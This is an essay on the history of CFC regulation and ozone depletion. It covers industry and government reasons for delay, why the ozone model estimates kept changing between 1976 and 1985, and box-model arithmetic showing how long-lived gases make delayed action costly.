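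British and French officials also suspected American motives. The first ozone scare, at the start of the 1970s, had been about supersonic airliners, and the United States had granted only limited landing rights to their Concorde. The officials wondered whether the CFC issue was another way to harm the Concorde programme. West Germany wanted stronger European rules, but the Council had to agree unanimously, and Britain and France blocked them.

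The British government's 1979 report found that scientific understanding was advancing rapidly but "still inadequate in many respects". When a member of Parliament asked in June 1980 whether ministers would limit nonessential uses, the answer in Hansard's *HC Deb 18 June 1980 vol 986 cc534-5W* (1980) simply cited the European measures.

In the United States, industry had to organize to stop the EPA from going further. DuPont helped set up the Alliance in September 1980, a month before the agency published its notice. The group brought the producers together with the many businesses that bought CFCs. Ronald Reagan won the presidency that November. Anne Gorsuch, his first head of the EPA, called the ozone theory "highly controversial" and said that other countries' scientists would apparently need more data before they accepted it as grounds for further action. Rowlands writes that she dismissed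 ozone depletion as just another environmental scare, but the words he quotes from her are milder.

Soon after taking office in 1981, Reagan signed Executive Order 12291, which required a cost-benefit analysis for every major new regulation. The EPA could still regulate CFCs, but the order made doing so harder to justify. Companies could estimate the price of new equipment, while the EPA would have had to put a value on cancers that might occur decades later because of ozone loss that nobody had yet measured. Rowlands cites an economist who observed that no study at the time compared the damage from CFCs with the cost of limiting them. Some EPA work fell back on minor costs that could be estimated, such as the cost of replacing plastics damaged by ultraviolet light.

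Falling estimates of ozone loss made the benefits of regulation look smaller, and a recession made any threat to jobs look worse. Gorsuch and her colleagues were hostile to regulation in general, but these reasons for delay did not depend on that hostility.

### Public attention after the spray ban

Few voters were pressing for further restrictions on CFCs. After the ban on sprays, Brodeur reported, "public concern about the problem virtually disappeared", because most Americans believed that the country had averted the danger. The ban had dealt with the use of CFCs that people handled every day. They had no similar way to boycott the solvents used to clean circuit boards, and few would have given up their refrigerators.

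Maxwell and Briscoe even say that industry no longer needed a lobbying organization to discourage regulation. When Brodeur visited the chemist Rowland about four years after the ban, Rowland showed him a clipping about a company that had invested $10 million in a new CFC plant. Rowland took this as a sign that manufacturers no longer expected controls.

The figures support his view. In 1976 the world used about 470,000 tons of CFCs in sprays and 350,000 tons for everything else. By 1985 the amount in sprays had fallen by half, but other uses had grown to 540,000 tons. Most CFCs now went into products that the American ban did not cover.

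### Sincere and tactical doubt

Some of the people who argued for waiting were plainly sincere. Even Lovelock thought in 1978 that nobody could be sure which, if any, of the published measurements of atmospheric gases were correct. British government scientists distrusted the results of their own models, even though these agreed with the American ones. Many in business seem to have found the idea incredible. The chemist Rowland, interviewed in *A warm weather warning* (Ochert, 1999), recalled that they saw the link between underarm deodorant and a global problem as "environmentalism gone mad".

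There is also good evidence that the industry used doubt as a tactic. Makovsky, a public relations man who worked on its campaign against the spray ban, later said the campaign's real purpose was to buy time to find another propellant. He also said the ban would have come much sooner without it. Public relations people have a motive to exaggerate their success, so he may be wrong about the effect, but he is a better witness to the aim, which had little to do with waiting for scientists to settle the question.

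DuPont's motives are harder to judge. It paid for outside research, and independent scientists shared some of its objections. But it asked for more evidence after the first round had gone against it, and it had a large business to protect. A company that honestly distrusted models could have behaved this way, and so could one that was stalling. The published accounts of DuPont's decisions in the early 1980s contain nothing like Makovsky's admission.

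The European Community's reasons are clearer. Its Commission advised in 1980 that five years of research would not settle the matter, so the member governments could not have expected a short wait to bring an answer. In the same document, the Commission warned that cutting spray use by much more than 30 percent would probably cause social and economic problems in an industry that already had too many plants. The doubts about the models were real, but the 30 percent limit fits the economic warning much better than anything in the science.

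## How far the ozone models could be trusted

The dispute over CFCs was largely about how much of the ozone layer would eventually disappear. The National Academy of Sciences more than doubled its estimate in 1979 and then cut it twice. Whether those changes were a good reason to wait depends on what caused them.

### The estimates

Nearly all the published figures are for steady-state depletion, the loss a model predicts once emissions have stayed constant long enough for the atmosphere to stop changing. Later accounts often mistake them for forecasts for a particular year. Resources' *Aerosol Sprays* reported that Rowland and Molina expected a loss of 7 to 13 percent within 15 years. Reason's *The Hole Story*, a skeptical magazine article from 1992, gave the same range over 100 years. The longer period is much more plausible, because in 1976 the NAS expected a loss of only 3.5 percent after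 50 years.

In November 1979, a month before the NAS raised its own estimate of ozone depletion, a committee of the United Nations Environment Program (UNEP) settled on about 15 percent. The figure appears in UNEP's *Environmental Assessment of Ozone Layer Depletion and its Impact* (1980).

Ralph Cicerone, who had helped discover the chlorine cycle in 1973, wrote an appendix on the state of the science for the 1982 NAS report. In *Perturbations of the Stratosphere and Ozone Depletion*, he put the loss at "perhaps 6 percent". The NAS gave its lowest estimate in *Causes and Effects of Changes in Stratospheric Ozone* (1984). In *Model Predictions of Ozone Changes*, a chapter of the 1985 international assessment, Johnston, Kaufman and colleagues compared the models of six research groups and returned to the range the NAS had given in 1982.

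| Date | Estimate by | Constant emissions assumed | Eventual ozone loss | Stated range or error | Figure taken from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1970s | Rowland and Molina | Continued release | 7–13% | None beyond the range itself | Reason |
| 1976 | NAS | 1973 rate | About 7% (7.5% in some accounts) | 2–20% | Resources |
| Nov. 1979 | UN committee | 1977 rate | About 15% | None | UNEP |
| Dec. 1979 | NAS | 1977 rate | 16.5% | ± 11.5 points, at 95% confidence | Rabin |
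| Jan. 1981 | European workshop | 1977 rate | About 10% | None | Rabin |
| 1982 | NAS | Mid-1970s rate | 5–9%, or "perhaps 6" | "Considerable" uncertainty | Cicerone |
| 1984 | NAS | About the 1980 rate | 2–4% | None beyond the range itself | Johnston and colleagues |
| 1985 | Six modeling groups | 1980 rate | 5–9% | None beyond the range itself | Johnston and colleagues |

*The Hole Story* also reported that by 1984 the NAS thought total ozone might rise by 1 percent. That figure probably comes from a different kind of calculation, in which other gases increase along with CFCs, so it does not belong in this series.

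The estimates in the table are not strictly comparable because they assume slightly different emissions. Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California produced a more consistent series. Almost every year, its modelers used the current chemistry to recalculate the effect of holding emissions at the 1974 rate indefinitely. The calculated ozone loss was 14 percent in 1975, 7 in 1977, 19 in 1979, 5 in 1981, 4 in 1984 and 7 in 1985. Since the emissions were the same each time, these swings, which Johnston and colleagues called "growing pains", came entirely from changes in the science.

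### How a one-dimensional model worked

A one-dimensional model divides its single column of air into layers, from the ground to above the ozone. In each layer it keeps an account of every gas that matters. By 1984 a typical model had about 50 chemical species and 150 or more reactions, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Ozone less endangered*. For each gas in each layer, the computer solves an equation of this kind:

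∂n/∂t = P − L + ∂/∂z (K N ∂f/∂z)

The left side is the rate of change of n, the number of molecules of the gas per cubic centimeter. P is the rate at which sunlight and chemical reactions make the gas, and L is the rate at which they destroy it. The last term covers the gas that moves in from the layers above and below, where z is height, N is the density of the air, f is the gas's share of the air (n divided by N), and K is the mixing coefficient. The gas spreads from layers where f is high to layers where f is low, and a larger K makes it spread faster.

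The equations depend on one another because the destruction of ozone depends on chlorine monoxide, which depends on nitrogen dioxide, and so on. The modeler adds CFCs at the bottom of the modeled atmosphere at a fixed rate and runs the model until nothing changes. The predicted depletion is the difference in total ozone between this run and a second run without the added CFCs.

Modelers took the reaction rates from laboratory measurements. They chose K to reproduce the observed heights of long-lived gases, so the models matched those gases partly because they had been fitted to them. UNEP concluded that one-dimensional models described the present atmosphere about as accurately as anyone could measure it, but that their predictions of a changed atmosphere needed "some care". These models also treated the atmosphere as a single column without latitudes or seasons, so they could not have shown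 a loss confined to one region in one part of the year.

### Why the answer kept moving

The predicted change in total ozone was a small difference between larger changes at different heights. In one set of Livermore calculations from 1985, for an atmosphere with much more chlorine, ozone fell by 69 percent at 40 kilometers and by 11 percent at 30 kilometers, but rose by 4 percent at 20 kilometers. The gain occurs because thinner ozone higher up lets through more ultraviolet light, which makes new ozone below. Most of the ozone is in the lower layers, where a small percentage change has a large effect on the total, so the total loss in that calculation was only 7.7 percent.

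The models gave very similar results at 40 kilometers. Assuming constant emissions at the 1980 rate and ignoring the effect of changing temperatures, four of the six groups, including DuPont's, calculated ozone losses between 62 and 64 percent at that height. Cicerone had written in the 1982 report that there was "no serious doubt" about a strong disturbance of the upper stratosphere. His doubts concerned the air below 30 kilometers, where the chemistry is more complicated and the winds matter more.

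Much of the uncertainty in that lower region came from hydroxyl, the reactive fragment of a water molecule. Hydroxyl increases the damage from chlorine by freeing chlorine atoms from hydrogen chloride and by turning nitrogen dioxide into nitric acid. The second reaction leaves less nitrogen dioxide to combine with chlorine monoxide and form chlorine nitrate, which does not attack ozone. So any laboratory result that raised the calculated amount of hydroxyl also raised the predicted ozone loss from CFCs.

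The main revisions followed from this. The earliest models left out chlorine nitrate altogether, and when modelers added it in 1976 the predicted loss fell. In 1977 a new measurement showed that nitric oxide reacts much faster than chemists had thought with hydroperoxyl, a fragment made of one hydrogen and two oxygen atoms:

HO₂ + NO → OH + NO₂

The reaction produces hydroxyl (OH), and the new rate raised the Livermore estimate from 7 percent to 19 percent. Then, between 1979 and 1981, laboratories revised the rates of several reactions that remove hydroxyl, including those with nitric acid and hydrogen peroxide. These changes lowered the calculated amount of hydroxyl in the lower stratosphere, and the estimate fell to 5 percent.

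Livermore had a second standard case, a large fleet of supersonic aircraft releasing nitrogen oxides at 20 kilometers, and its results support this explanation. The estimated effect of the aircraft on ozone went from a loss of 10 percent in 1974 to a gain of 4 percent in 1978 and back to a loss of 7 percent in 1981. From 1977 on, this estimate generally moved in the opposite direction to the CFC estimate. That would be expected if hydroxyl explained the changes in both, because hydroxyl deactivates nitrogen oxides and reactivates chlorine. Johnston and colleagues concluded that the swings had little to do with errors in the chlorine reactions themselves.

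This makes the record look less chaotic, since much of the trouble came from one poorly known quantity and not from a general ignorance of the stratosphere. But scientists found that quantity hard to check. In 1985 Johnston and colleagues were still asking for measurements of hydroxyl between 20 and 30 kilometers. In 1982, according to Cicerone, nobody had definitely detected in the atmosphere chlorine nitrate or four other compounds on which the calculations depended.

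### From one gas to several

Until about 1981, modelers mostly changed the amount of one gas and held everything else constant. By then it was clear that several other gases were increasing too, including methane by about 1 percent a year and nitrous oxide by about a quarter of a percent. Methane protects ozone, partly by turning chlorine atoms into hydrogen chloride. Carbon dioxide cools the stratosphere, which slows the reactions that destroy ozone. Nitrous oxide is a source of nitrogen oxides and by itself reduces ozone, but it also affects how much ozone chlorine can destroy.

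Predicted ozone loss depended heavily on what the models assumed about other gases. The 1985 assessment included a case with about 8 parts of chlorine per billion parts of stratospheric air, roughly the level that constant emissions at the 1980 rate would eventually produce. The level was about 2.5 parts per billion in 1980 and a little over 1 before CFCs. When only chlorine changed, the six groups' models predicted ozone losses of 3 to 9 percent. When the modelers also doubled methane and carbon dioxide and raised nitrous oxide by a fifth, one model predicted a slight gain and another no change, while the largest predicted loss was about 5 percent.

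This could reasonably have reassured an official, but it rested on weak assumptions. The projected doubling of methane assumed that the current trend would continue for about 75 years, although scientists did not know why methane was rising. The assumed offset also helped less if emissions kept growing. At 15 parts per billion of chlorine, with all the other gases included, the models again showed ozone losses, from 3.5 to almost 14 percent.

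### Constant estimates and growing use

A gas in the atmosphere reaches a steady state when it breaks down as fast as industry releases it. If emissions are E tons a year and the gas lasts T years on average, the amount in the air settles at E × T tons. For a gas with a lifetime of 75 years, emissions of a million tons a year eventually lead to 75 million tons. Doubling emissions doubles the final amount.

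Emissions that grow by 7 percent a year double in about ten years, and the atmosphere does not approach a steady state while the growth continues. If emissions grew at that rate from 1980 to 1990 and then stayed constant, the eventual amount of CFCs would be twice what the 1980 rate implied. If the ozone loss increased in proportion, the 1979 estimate of 16.5 percent would become 33 percent, close to the 32 percent the EPA calculated in 1980 for emissions held at their 1990 level. Rabin reported that the NAS, assuming growth of 7 percent a year, saw a 75 percent chance that the loss would eventually exceed 30 percent.

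The growth rate was itself a forecast, and at first it was too high. According to UNEP, world production of the two main CFCs fell by 17 percent between 1974 and 1978, and total use stayed roughly flat until 1983. Modelers in 1985 assumed growth of 0, 1.5 or 3 percent a year. Even within that narrower range, the amount of CFCs added to the atmosphere over 80 years varied by a factor of three, so uncertainty about future sales mattered about as much as uncertainty about chemistry. The calculations also left out separate growth in CFC-113, a solvent used in electronics, and in several other chlorine compounds.

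The low estimates of the early 1980s, which forecast an ozone loss of 2 to 4 percent, assumed that emissions would never rise. Citing them as a reason not to freeze production was therefore a mistake, because they did not show how much ozone would be lost if emissions grew.

### Disproportionate losses at high chlorine

In the calculation above, doubling the chlorine doubles the damage. In November 1984 three Harvard scientists, Michael Prather, Michael McElroy and Steven Wofsy, argued in *Nature* that the damage could grow much faster than that. Harold Schiff, who had headed the NAS panel that produced the 16.5 percent figure, wrote a commentary on their paper in the same journal, "Atmospheric chemistry: Ozone fears revisited" (Schiff 1984).

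The argument concerns the balance between chlorine and nitrogen in the lower stratosphere. As long as nitrogen compounds are more plentiful, nitrogen dioxide converts much of the chlorine monoxide into harmless chlorine nitrate. Each conversion uses up a molecule of nitrogen dioxide, so when chlorine becomes nearly as plentiful as nitrogen, little nitrogen dioxide is left to convert the rest. Other nitrogen compounds that normally remove hydroxyl also become scarce, so hydroxyl increases and releases more chlorine from hydrogen chloride.

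In the 1985 comparison, Harvard's model calculated an ozone loss of 2.9 percent with chlorine at 8 parts per billion and 17.8 percent at 15 parts per billion. Doubling the added chlorine thus multiplied the loss by about six. In the other one-dimensional models, the loss also rose faster than the added chlorine, though less sharply. Livermore's, for example, went from 5.1 to 12.2 percent. Adding methane and nitrous oxide weakened the effect, reducing Harvard's loss at the higher chlorine level to 8.2 percent.

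The finding meant that a low estimate of ozone loss at present emissions gave policymakers little indication of the loss if emissions doubled, which would take ten years at 7 percent growth.

There was also good evidence against a sharp acceleration in ozone loss as chlorine rose. By 1985 a few groups had two-dimensional models, which include latitude as well as height and can show air moving from the tropics toward the poles. In a two-dimensional model from the company Atmospheric and Environmental Research, the loss rose almost in proportion to chlorine, from 8.5 percent at the lower chlorine level to 18 percent at the higher one. In the same company's one-dimensional model, it rose from 4.6 to 15 percent. In a Norwegian model by Isaksen and Stordal, the loss stayed nearly proportional until chlorine had risen by about 12 parts per billion. The sharp acceleration may therefore have resulted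 mostly from treating the atmosphere as a single column.

But the two-dimensional models were no more reassuring. They predicted larger losses at the lower level of chlorine, which removed both the acceleration and the apparently safe range in the Harvard results. The predicted losses also varied greatly by place. In the company's model, each added part per billion of chlorine removed about 0.6 percent of the ozone over the equator in winter and about 2.5 percent near the North Pole.

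### The missing surface chemistry

All these models shared an omission. They treated the stratosphere as a mixture of gases and left out reactions on the surfaces of particles, as Molina and Rowland had in 1974. Two of the missing reactions turned out to be crucial:

ClONO₂ + HCl → Cl₂ + HNO₃

ClONO₂ + H₂O → HOCl + HNO₃

Chlorine nitrate (ClONO₂) and hydrogen chloride (HCl) are the two main compounds that keep chlorine from reacting with ozone. As gases, they barely react with each other. On the ice clouds that form at about −80°C in the Antarctic winter, they react quickly and release chlorine in forms that even weak sunlight can split. The reaction also produces nitric acid (HNO₃), which stays in the ice, so when the sun returns in spring there is little nitrogen dioxide in the air to recapture the chlorine. The chlorine then destroys ozone mainly through a cycle in which two molecules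 of chlorine monoxide combine. Unlike the cycle in the original theory, this one does not need single oxygen atoms, which are scarce at those heights.

Chemists had considered both surface reactions. *Effect of Chlorofluorocarbons on the Atmosphere* (Block, Magid and Ward, 1985) summarized the research that CFC manufacturers had funded, about $17 million worth by then. In one early project, John Birks of the University of Illinois tested the two reactions on walls coated with sulfuric acid and found them too slow to matter in the stratosphere. Sulfuric acid was a sensible choice because most stratospheric particles are droplets of it, but the result didn't show how fast the reactions would go on ice.

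Another project in the same program, at the University of California, Riverside, came closer to the answer. Roger Atkinson set out to measure how fast chlorine nitrate reacts with water vapor and hydrogen chloride as gases. Earlier measurements were unreliable because solid surfaces seemed to speed up both reactions strongly, so Atkinson planned to use very large chambers to minimize the gases' contact with the walls. This was the right way to measure reaction rates for a model that contained only gases, but it was designed to avoid the surface effect that mattered over Antarctica.

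Researchers had considered the possibility of missing chemistry. The *Introduction and Science Summary* of the 1985 assessment listed surface reactions among its special issues and recommended a continued search for missing processes. It also noted that nobody had identified a significant new catalytic cycle since the previous assessment, which covered the science up to 1981. UNEP's committee had been more confident in 1979, when it thought the chance of discovering a reaction that would seriously upset the predictions "decreases with time". The 15 percent prediction it was defending fell by a third within fourteen months.

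The models' error is easiest to see in the Antarctic. At 85 degrees south, the two-dimensional model described above predicted a loss of about 2 percent of ozone for each added part per billion of chlorine. Chlorine had risen by less than 2 parts per billion by the early 1980s, so the model implied a loss of 3 or 4 percent at most. The British measurements showed that about half the ozone was disappearing each spring.

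The models also underestimated ozone loss outside the polar regions, though by less. The Ozone Trends Panel reported in 1988 that ozone over the Northern Hemisphere had been declining by 0.2 percent a year for 17 years, according to Reason. The total, about 3 percent, was roughly the final global loss that the NAS had predicted in 1984 and had not expected for many decades. The comparison is loose because the panel's figure covers one hemisphere and the NAS figure covers the whole world. Reactions on surfaces again explain part of the difference. Droplets of sulfuric acid tie up nitrogen compounds, much as the ice clouds do, and are found worldwide, especially after volcanic eruptions.

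The models were right that CFCs destroy ozone and right about the chlorine cycle in the upper stratosphere, but they underestimated the ozone loss at the chlorine levels the world reached. Nobody can check their steady-state predictions, because governments cut emissions long before the atmosphere could reach a steady state.

### What a forecaster should have concluded

When the NAS published its 1984 figure, The Christian Science Monitor commented that the falling estimates suggested the United States had banned CFC sprays "more out of fear than foresight". This inference has some merit, because the newer estimates rested on better laboratory data and so deserved more weight than the old ones. But the Monitor also noted that some reaction rates were still unknown and that important reactions might be missing, which gave as much reason to distrust a low estimate as a high one.

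Cicerone had made this point two years earlier, writing that there was uncertainty "on the high and low sides" and that it would not be surprising if the best estimates continued to oscillate. A forecaster who took him seriously would not have treated 2 to 4 percent as final. The average of Livermore's six results is about 9 percent, and someone who had moved only part of the way toward each new figure would have stayed within a few points of that throughout.

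As the models were revised, the aircraft estimate changed sign twice, so in 1978 a forecaster could not say whether such a fleet would reduce ozone or increase it. Livermore's CFC estimate was always a loss, ranging from 4 to 19 percent. Only the calculations with several gases left it unclear whether the total effect would be a loss, and then mainly at the lower level of chlorine. The revisions justified doubt about any precise figure, but they were a poor reason to doubt that CFCs do damage.

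The changes in the estimates would have been a better argument for waiting if research had been narrowing the range of error. The 1979 report gave an error of 11.5 points at 95 percent confidence, equivalent to a standard deviation of about 5.9 points. For the 1985 assessment, Livermore ran its model about a hundred times, each time picking the reaction rates at random from within their margins of error, and found a standard deviation of 5.8 points in the total loss. The two studies assumed different emissions and may have counted different errors, so the close match is partly a coincidence. Still, six years of laboratory work had moved the central estimate a long way without making it noticeably more certain. Johnston and colleagues said there was still room for large changes.

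The spread was also lopsided, with most of the Livermore runs clustered near the central estimate of 7.7 percent and a long tail toward larger losses. The researchers had excluded two extreme cases, both with very large losses, to keep them from dominating the statistics. There was some justification for this, since those runs gave far less reactive nitrogen than the real stratosphere contains.

Whether a wide range calls for more caution depends on how harm increases with ozone loss. By the NAS's rule of thumb, each 1 percent of ozone lost would add about 4 percent to cases of nonmelanoma skin cancer. If harm is proportional to ozone loss, uncertainty doesn't change the expected harm, so a forecaster who gives equal odds to losses of 1 and 13 percent should expect the same number of cancers as one who is sure of 7 percent. If large losses do more than proportional damage, for example to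 crops or marine life, the uncertainty increases the expected harm.

None of these calculations could allow for the ice clouds. Choosing reaction rates at random tests only the reactions included in the model. The agreement among the six groups in 1985 was also weak evidence, because they had all used the same recommended reaction rates and the same kind of gas chemistry, and so could all miss the same reactions. Livermore's results stayed between 4 and 7 percent from 1981 to 1985, which looked like convergence, but the models still lacked the process that mattered most over Antarctica.

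A forecaster in 1984 could not have known that adding what the models lacked would raise the predicted ozone loss. Chlorine nitrate had also been missing at first, and adding it had lowered the estimate. The 1982 NAS report had warned that, "if history is a guide", there might be more surprises. That justified a range wider in both directions than any published. But the loss could exceed the central estimate by far more than it could fall short of it, since CFCs alone could hardly cause less than almost no loss and might cause many times the central estimate.

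## What the delay between emission and harm implies for timing

The doubts about the models mostly concerned how much ozone a given amount of chlorine would destroy. The rate at which chlorine would build up was easier to predict, and advocates of early action relied on those predictions. Molina and Rowland estimated in 1974 that CFCs last 40 to 150 years in the air. *Stratospheric ozone, global warming, and the principle of unintended consequences* (2013), a review of the ozone problem, quotes their paper's conclusion. Even if emissions did not increase, Molina and Rowland expected concentrations to reach 10 to 30 times the level at the time, and they thought the atmosphere could probably not absorb that much chlorine without consequences.

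Because CFCs last so long in the atmosphere, steady emissions could raise their concentration thirtyfold. Most of the argument against delaying regulation also follows from this long lifetime.

### One box of air

Treat the atmosphere as a single well-mixed box. Industry adds E tons of a gas each year. Sunlight destroys a fixed share of whatever the box holds, 1/T a year, where T is the atmospheric lifetime. The amount in the box, C, then changes at the rate

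dC/dt = E − C/T

If the box starts empty and E never changes, the amount after t years is

C(t) = E·T·(1 − e^(−t/T))

At first the box holds little, so little breaks down, and the stock grows by almost E tons a year. As the box fills, more breaks down each year, and the stock levels off at the steady-state amount, E × T.

CFC-12 has an atmospheric lifetime of about 100 years (Willi and colleagues used 102 years, and 52 for CFC-11). At that lifetime, constant emissions of a million tons a year would eventually raise the stock to 100 million tons. After 20 years the stock would be 18 million tons, and the atmosphere would destroy a hundredth of it each year, about 180,000 tons. Industry would therefore have to cut its emissions by 82 percent just to keep the stock from growing.

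In 1986, as Maxwell and Briscoe report, EPA officials were saying publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in CFC production would stop chlorine from accumulating. Anyone who knew the lifetime of CFC-12 and roughly how long industry had been releasing it could have worked out a similar figure on paper. But it must have sounded extreme to people who thought of CFCs as an ordinary pollutant like smoke, which clears soon after emissions stop.

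Smaller cuts only slow the stock's growth. If industry froze its emissions after 20 years, the stock would still rise to more than five times its level at that point. If industry instead halved them, roughly what the Montreal Protocol first required, the stock would level off at 50 million tons, nearly three times its level at the time of the cut.

Suppose a government waits ten more years for better evidence while emissions stay the same. The stock grows from 18 to 26 million tons, a rise of 43 percent. If all emissions then stop, the stock decays by the factor e^(−t/T), with T = 100 years, and takes 100 × ln(1.43), or about 36 years, to return to 18 million tons. Counting the ten years of waiting, the stock reaches each lower level about 46 years later than if emissions had stopped at the start.

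| Years of constant emissions so far | Stock as a share of its final level | Cut needed to hold it there | Rise after ten more years | Years to fall back after a complete stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 90% | 90% | 64 |
| 20 | 18% | 82% | 43% | 36 |
| 30 | 26% | 74% | 27% | 24 |
| 50 | 39% | 61% | 15% | 14 |

In the fourth column, delay looks most harmful at the beginning largely because the stock is still small then. Ten years of emissions leave about 9.5 million tons in the air at the end of the decade, however much was there before. So if harm is proportional to the stock, an early decade of emissions does as much harm as a later one. Early delay is worse than late delay only if something else is also true, for instance that emissions are growing or that damage rises sharply above some level of chlorine.

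The result also depends on how long CFCs last in the atmosphere, which was uncertain in 1974. At the short end of Molina and Rowland's range, a lifetime of 40 years, holding the stock flat after 20 years takes a 61 percent cut in emissions, and a ten-year delay takes 12 years to undo. With a lifetime of 150 years, the figures are 88 percent and 56 years. Even the 61 percent cut is far larger than anything governments were considering in the early 1980s.

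The British calculation behind the European Commission's five-year wait found that four more years of emissions would raise the peak ozone loss from 0.5 to 0.6 percent. In the box, four more years after the first 20 raise the stock by 18 percent, which is consistent with the British figures given their rounding. But the higher stock then takes 16 years to fall back to its year-20 level, so the whole recovery runs about 20 years late. By comparing only the peaks, the Commission left out this delay, which is long because the gas has a long lifetime.

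### Growth in use and gas in storage

Emissions were not constant. If they have long grown at a rate g, the stock grows at the same rate and equals E/(g + 1/T), where E is current emissions and T is the atmospheric lifetime. This is 1/(1 + gT) of the level the stock would eventually reach if emissions stayed at today's rate. With a lifetime of 100 years and growth of 5 percent a year, as in world CFC production after 1983, the fraction is one-sixth, and holding the stock constant requires cutting emissions by 83 percent. With 10 percent growth, the fraction is one-eleventh, so the stock would rise elevenfold even if emissions never grew again, which is at the low end of Molina and Rowland's range of 10 to 30 times.

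Delay also takes longer to undo when emissions are growing. Ten years of 5 percent annual growth raise the atmospheric stock by 63 percent, compared with 43 percent without growth, and the stock then takes 49 years to fall back to its earlier level even if emissions stop completely. Each year of delay therefore takes nearly five years of decay to reverse.

The box model also assumes that CFCs escape as soon as factories make them. This is nearly true for sprays, which people empty within months. But a refrigerator holds its gas until it leaks or someone scraps it, and rigid insulating foam can hold CFCs for decades. Engineers call this stored gas the bank.

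An example with invented but plausible numbers shows how the bank of CFCs held in equipment affects timing. Factories make a million tons a year. Half escapes at once, and half goes into equipment that leaks 5 percent of its contents each year. After 20 years, the equipment holds 6.3 million tons and the air holds 12.5 million. If every factory then shuts, the equipment still leaks about 316,000 tons in the first year, while the atmosphere destroys only about 125,000. The amount in the air keeps rising for 16 or 17 years, peaks 11 percent above its level at the shutdown, and returns to that level 41 years after the shutdown.

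The bank of CFCs held in existing products became more important after 1978 because the use of CFCs in sprays fell and much of the growth came in refrigeration and foam. A government can ban production quickly, but it can reduce leaks from existing equipment only by getting people to collect the gas from each machine and destroy it.

The time air takes to rise from the ground to the ozone layer adds a further delay, averaging about three years over the middle latitudes and about five over the poles. This is short compared with the lifetime of CFCs, but it means that chlorine in the stratosphere keeps rising for a while after it has peaked near the ground.

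### An argument with a condition in it

The arithmetic in the table is based only on the emissions and the lifetime, and Lovelock's measurements had already shown that nearly all the CFC-11 ever made was still in the air. Because it doesn't depend on any ozone model, it is the most secure part of the advocates' case.

The lag can't support the theory that CFCs destroy ozone, because the equations behind it also describe the build-up of a harmless long-lived gas. They show that acting late means more damage for longer if the theory is true, but they don't change the chance that it is true. Two people who gave the theory a 10 percent and a 90 percent chance should have agreed on how much chlorine a ten-year delay would add, but not on how much to worry about it. How to weigh the lag against the chance that the theory is wrong is a separate problem.

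Advocates sometimes blurred the difference between evidence that a danger is real and reasons to take a plausible danger more seriously. The warning that "we may not be able to undo it" is a reason of the second kind, though it can sound like evidence.

People who wanted to wait could also cite the lag. Willi and colleagues point out that in 1974 scientists expected noticeable depletion only around the middle of the twenty-first century, if emissions continued. There seemed to be plenty of time, and one more year of emissions after the first 20 would add only 4 or 5 percent to the stock. That was correct for a single year, but people could make the same argument every year, and ten such years would add 43 percent. The slow onset also gave less protection than it seemed to, because when the damage appeared, most of the gas that would cause later damage would already be in the air or in refrigerators.

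### What earlier action would have changed

Estimating the harm caused by the delay requires a comparison with a scenario in which governments acted sooner. Willi and colleagues constructed such a scenario in 2021. One of them, the atmospheric chemist A. R. Ravishankara, had discussed the question at some length with Molina.

In this scenario, the whole world starts replacing CFCs in 1975, the year after the warning. CFC use in sprays falls by 97 percent at once. Soft, open-cell foams are made almost entirely with other blowing agents, and rigid foams use half as much CFC. Better servicing of equipment cuts remaining production by a quarter. Use of CFC-113, the electronics solvent, ends in 1975. From 1980, HCFC-22, a related gas that lasts only about 12 years in the air, replaces CFC-12 in a fifth of its refrigerant uses. The remaining CFC use continues until the cuts that followed the Montreal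 Protocol.

The researchers then used CFC production to calculate chlorine in the stratosphere, but did not simulate ozone itself. They tracked each year's production of CFC-11 and CFC-12 separately, assuming that rigid foam released its gas on one schedule, refrigeration and air conditioning on another, and all other uses immediately. They chose the schedules to match measured concentrations. They used the resulting emissions and the gases' known lifetimes to calculate how much of each gas reached the stratosphere, then combined the gases into a single measure of ozone-destroying power, equivalent effective stratospheric chlorine. This measure adds up chlorine and bromine, giving bromine more weight because it destroys more ozone.

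| | Middle latitudes | Polar regions |
|---|---|---|
| Peak chlorine compared with what happened | About 20% lower | About 30% lower |
| Year in which the real world passed that peak | About 1987 | About 1985 |
| Recovery | About 20 years sooner | About 25 years sooner |

Recovery means that chlorine returns to its 1980 level in the middle latitudes and falls below about 2,000 parts per trillion at the poles, roughly the level at which a distinct ozone hole first formed. Earlier controls would have kept global ozone loss well below the roughly 5 percent it reached at its worst in the 1990s and early 2000s. The peak would still have come at about the same time, because old equipment would have kept leaking and the gas already in the air would have stayed there.

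The box model gives a rough check on these results. If two stocks of a gas with a 100-year lifetime peak at the same time, and one peak is 20 percent lower, the larger stock takes 100 × ln(1/0.8), or about 22 years, to fall to the level of the smaller peak. This is close to the 20 years in the study. For the poles, the same calculation gives 36 years, compared with 25 in the study, probably because the total includes CFC-11 and other gases that break down faster.

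In Willi and colleagues' scenario, the ozone hole would still have formed, though smaller and shallower, because polar chlorine would have passed the threshold anyway. They conclude that the 1974 warning was already too late to prevent the hole, which is a little stronger than their calculation allows. They did not test a complete halt. Their scenario assumes that a good deal of CFC use continues into the late 1980s and that emissions of halons (fire-extinguishing gases that contain bromine), carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform are the same as in reality. They showed only that a vigorous program of substitution, begun within a year of the first paper, would not have been enough.

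Early action would also have slowed global warming. By one estimate, it would have avoided the equivalent of 85 billion tons of carbon dioxide between 1975 and 2000, equal to about 16 percent of the world's actual carbon dioxide emissions in those years.

Willi and colleagues call their assumptions conservative, and in some respects they are. The scenario leaves the other ozone-depleting gases unchanged and omits HFC-134a, a refrigerant that does not harm ozone and that chemists had developed and tested in the 1970s.

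The dates are much more generous. Several of the substitutes are ones that companies announced between 1988 and 1990, with the Protocol already signed. Bell Laboratories and AT&T introduced a cleaning fluid made from plant oils in January 1988. German manufacturers announced in December 1989 that they could halve the CFC-12 in insulating foam. The machines that recover refrigerant from car air conditioners date from 1989. Moving such things back to the mid-1970s assumes that engineers would have found them as quickly then. In the AT&T case that is believable, since the research took only a year, but the new fluid could replace just half of the CFC-113 in use, and the scenario ends all of it. (This hardly affects the result, because so little CFC-113 was in use in the early 1970s.)

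The assumption about sprays is the best supported and matters most, because sprays made up more than half of CFC sales. American manufacturers eliminated nearly all their CFC propellants, but they took about four years and had help from a consumer boycott. The scenario assumes that every country does the same in one year.

The scenario is even less plausible politically. In 1975 balloon samples were only beginning to confirm that CFCs broke down at the predicted heights. Willi and colleagues acknowledge the scientific doubts of the time and say they do not consider the actual course of events unreasonable. Their results are best read as an upper estimate of what substitution could have achieved with the political will that existed only after 1987.

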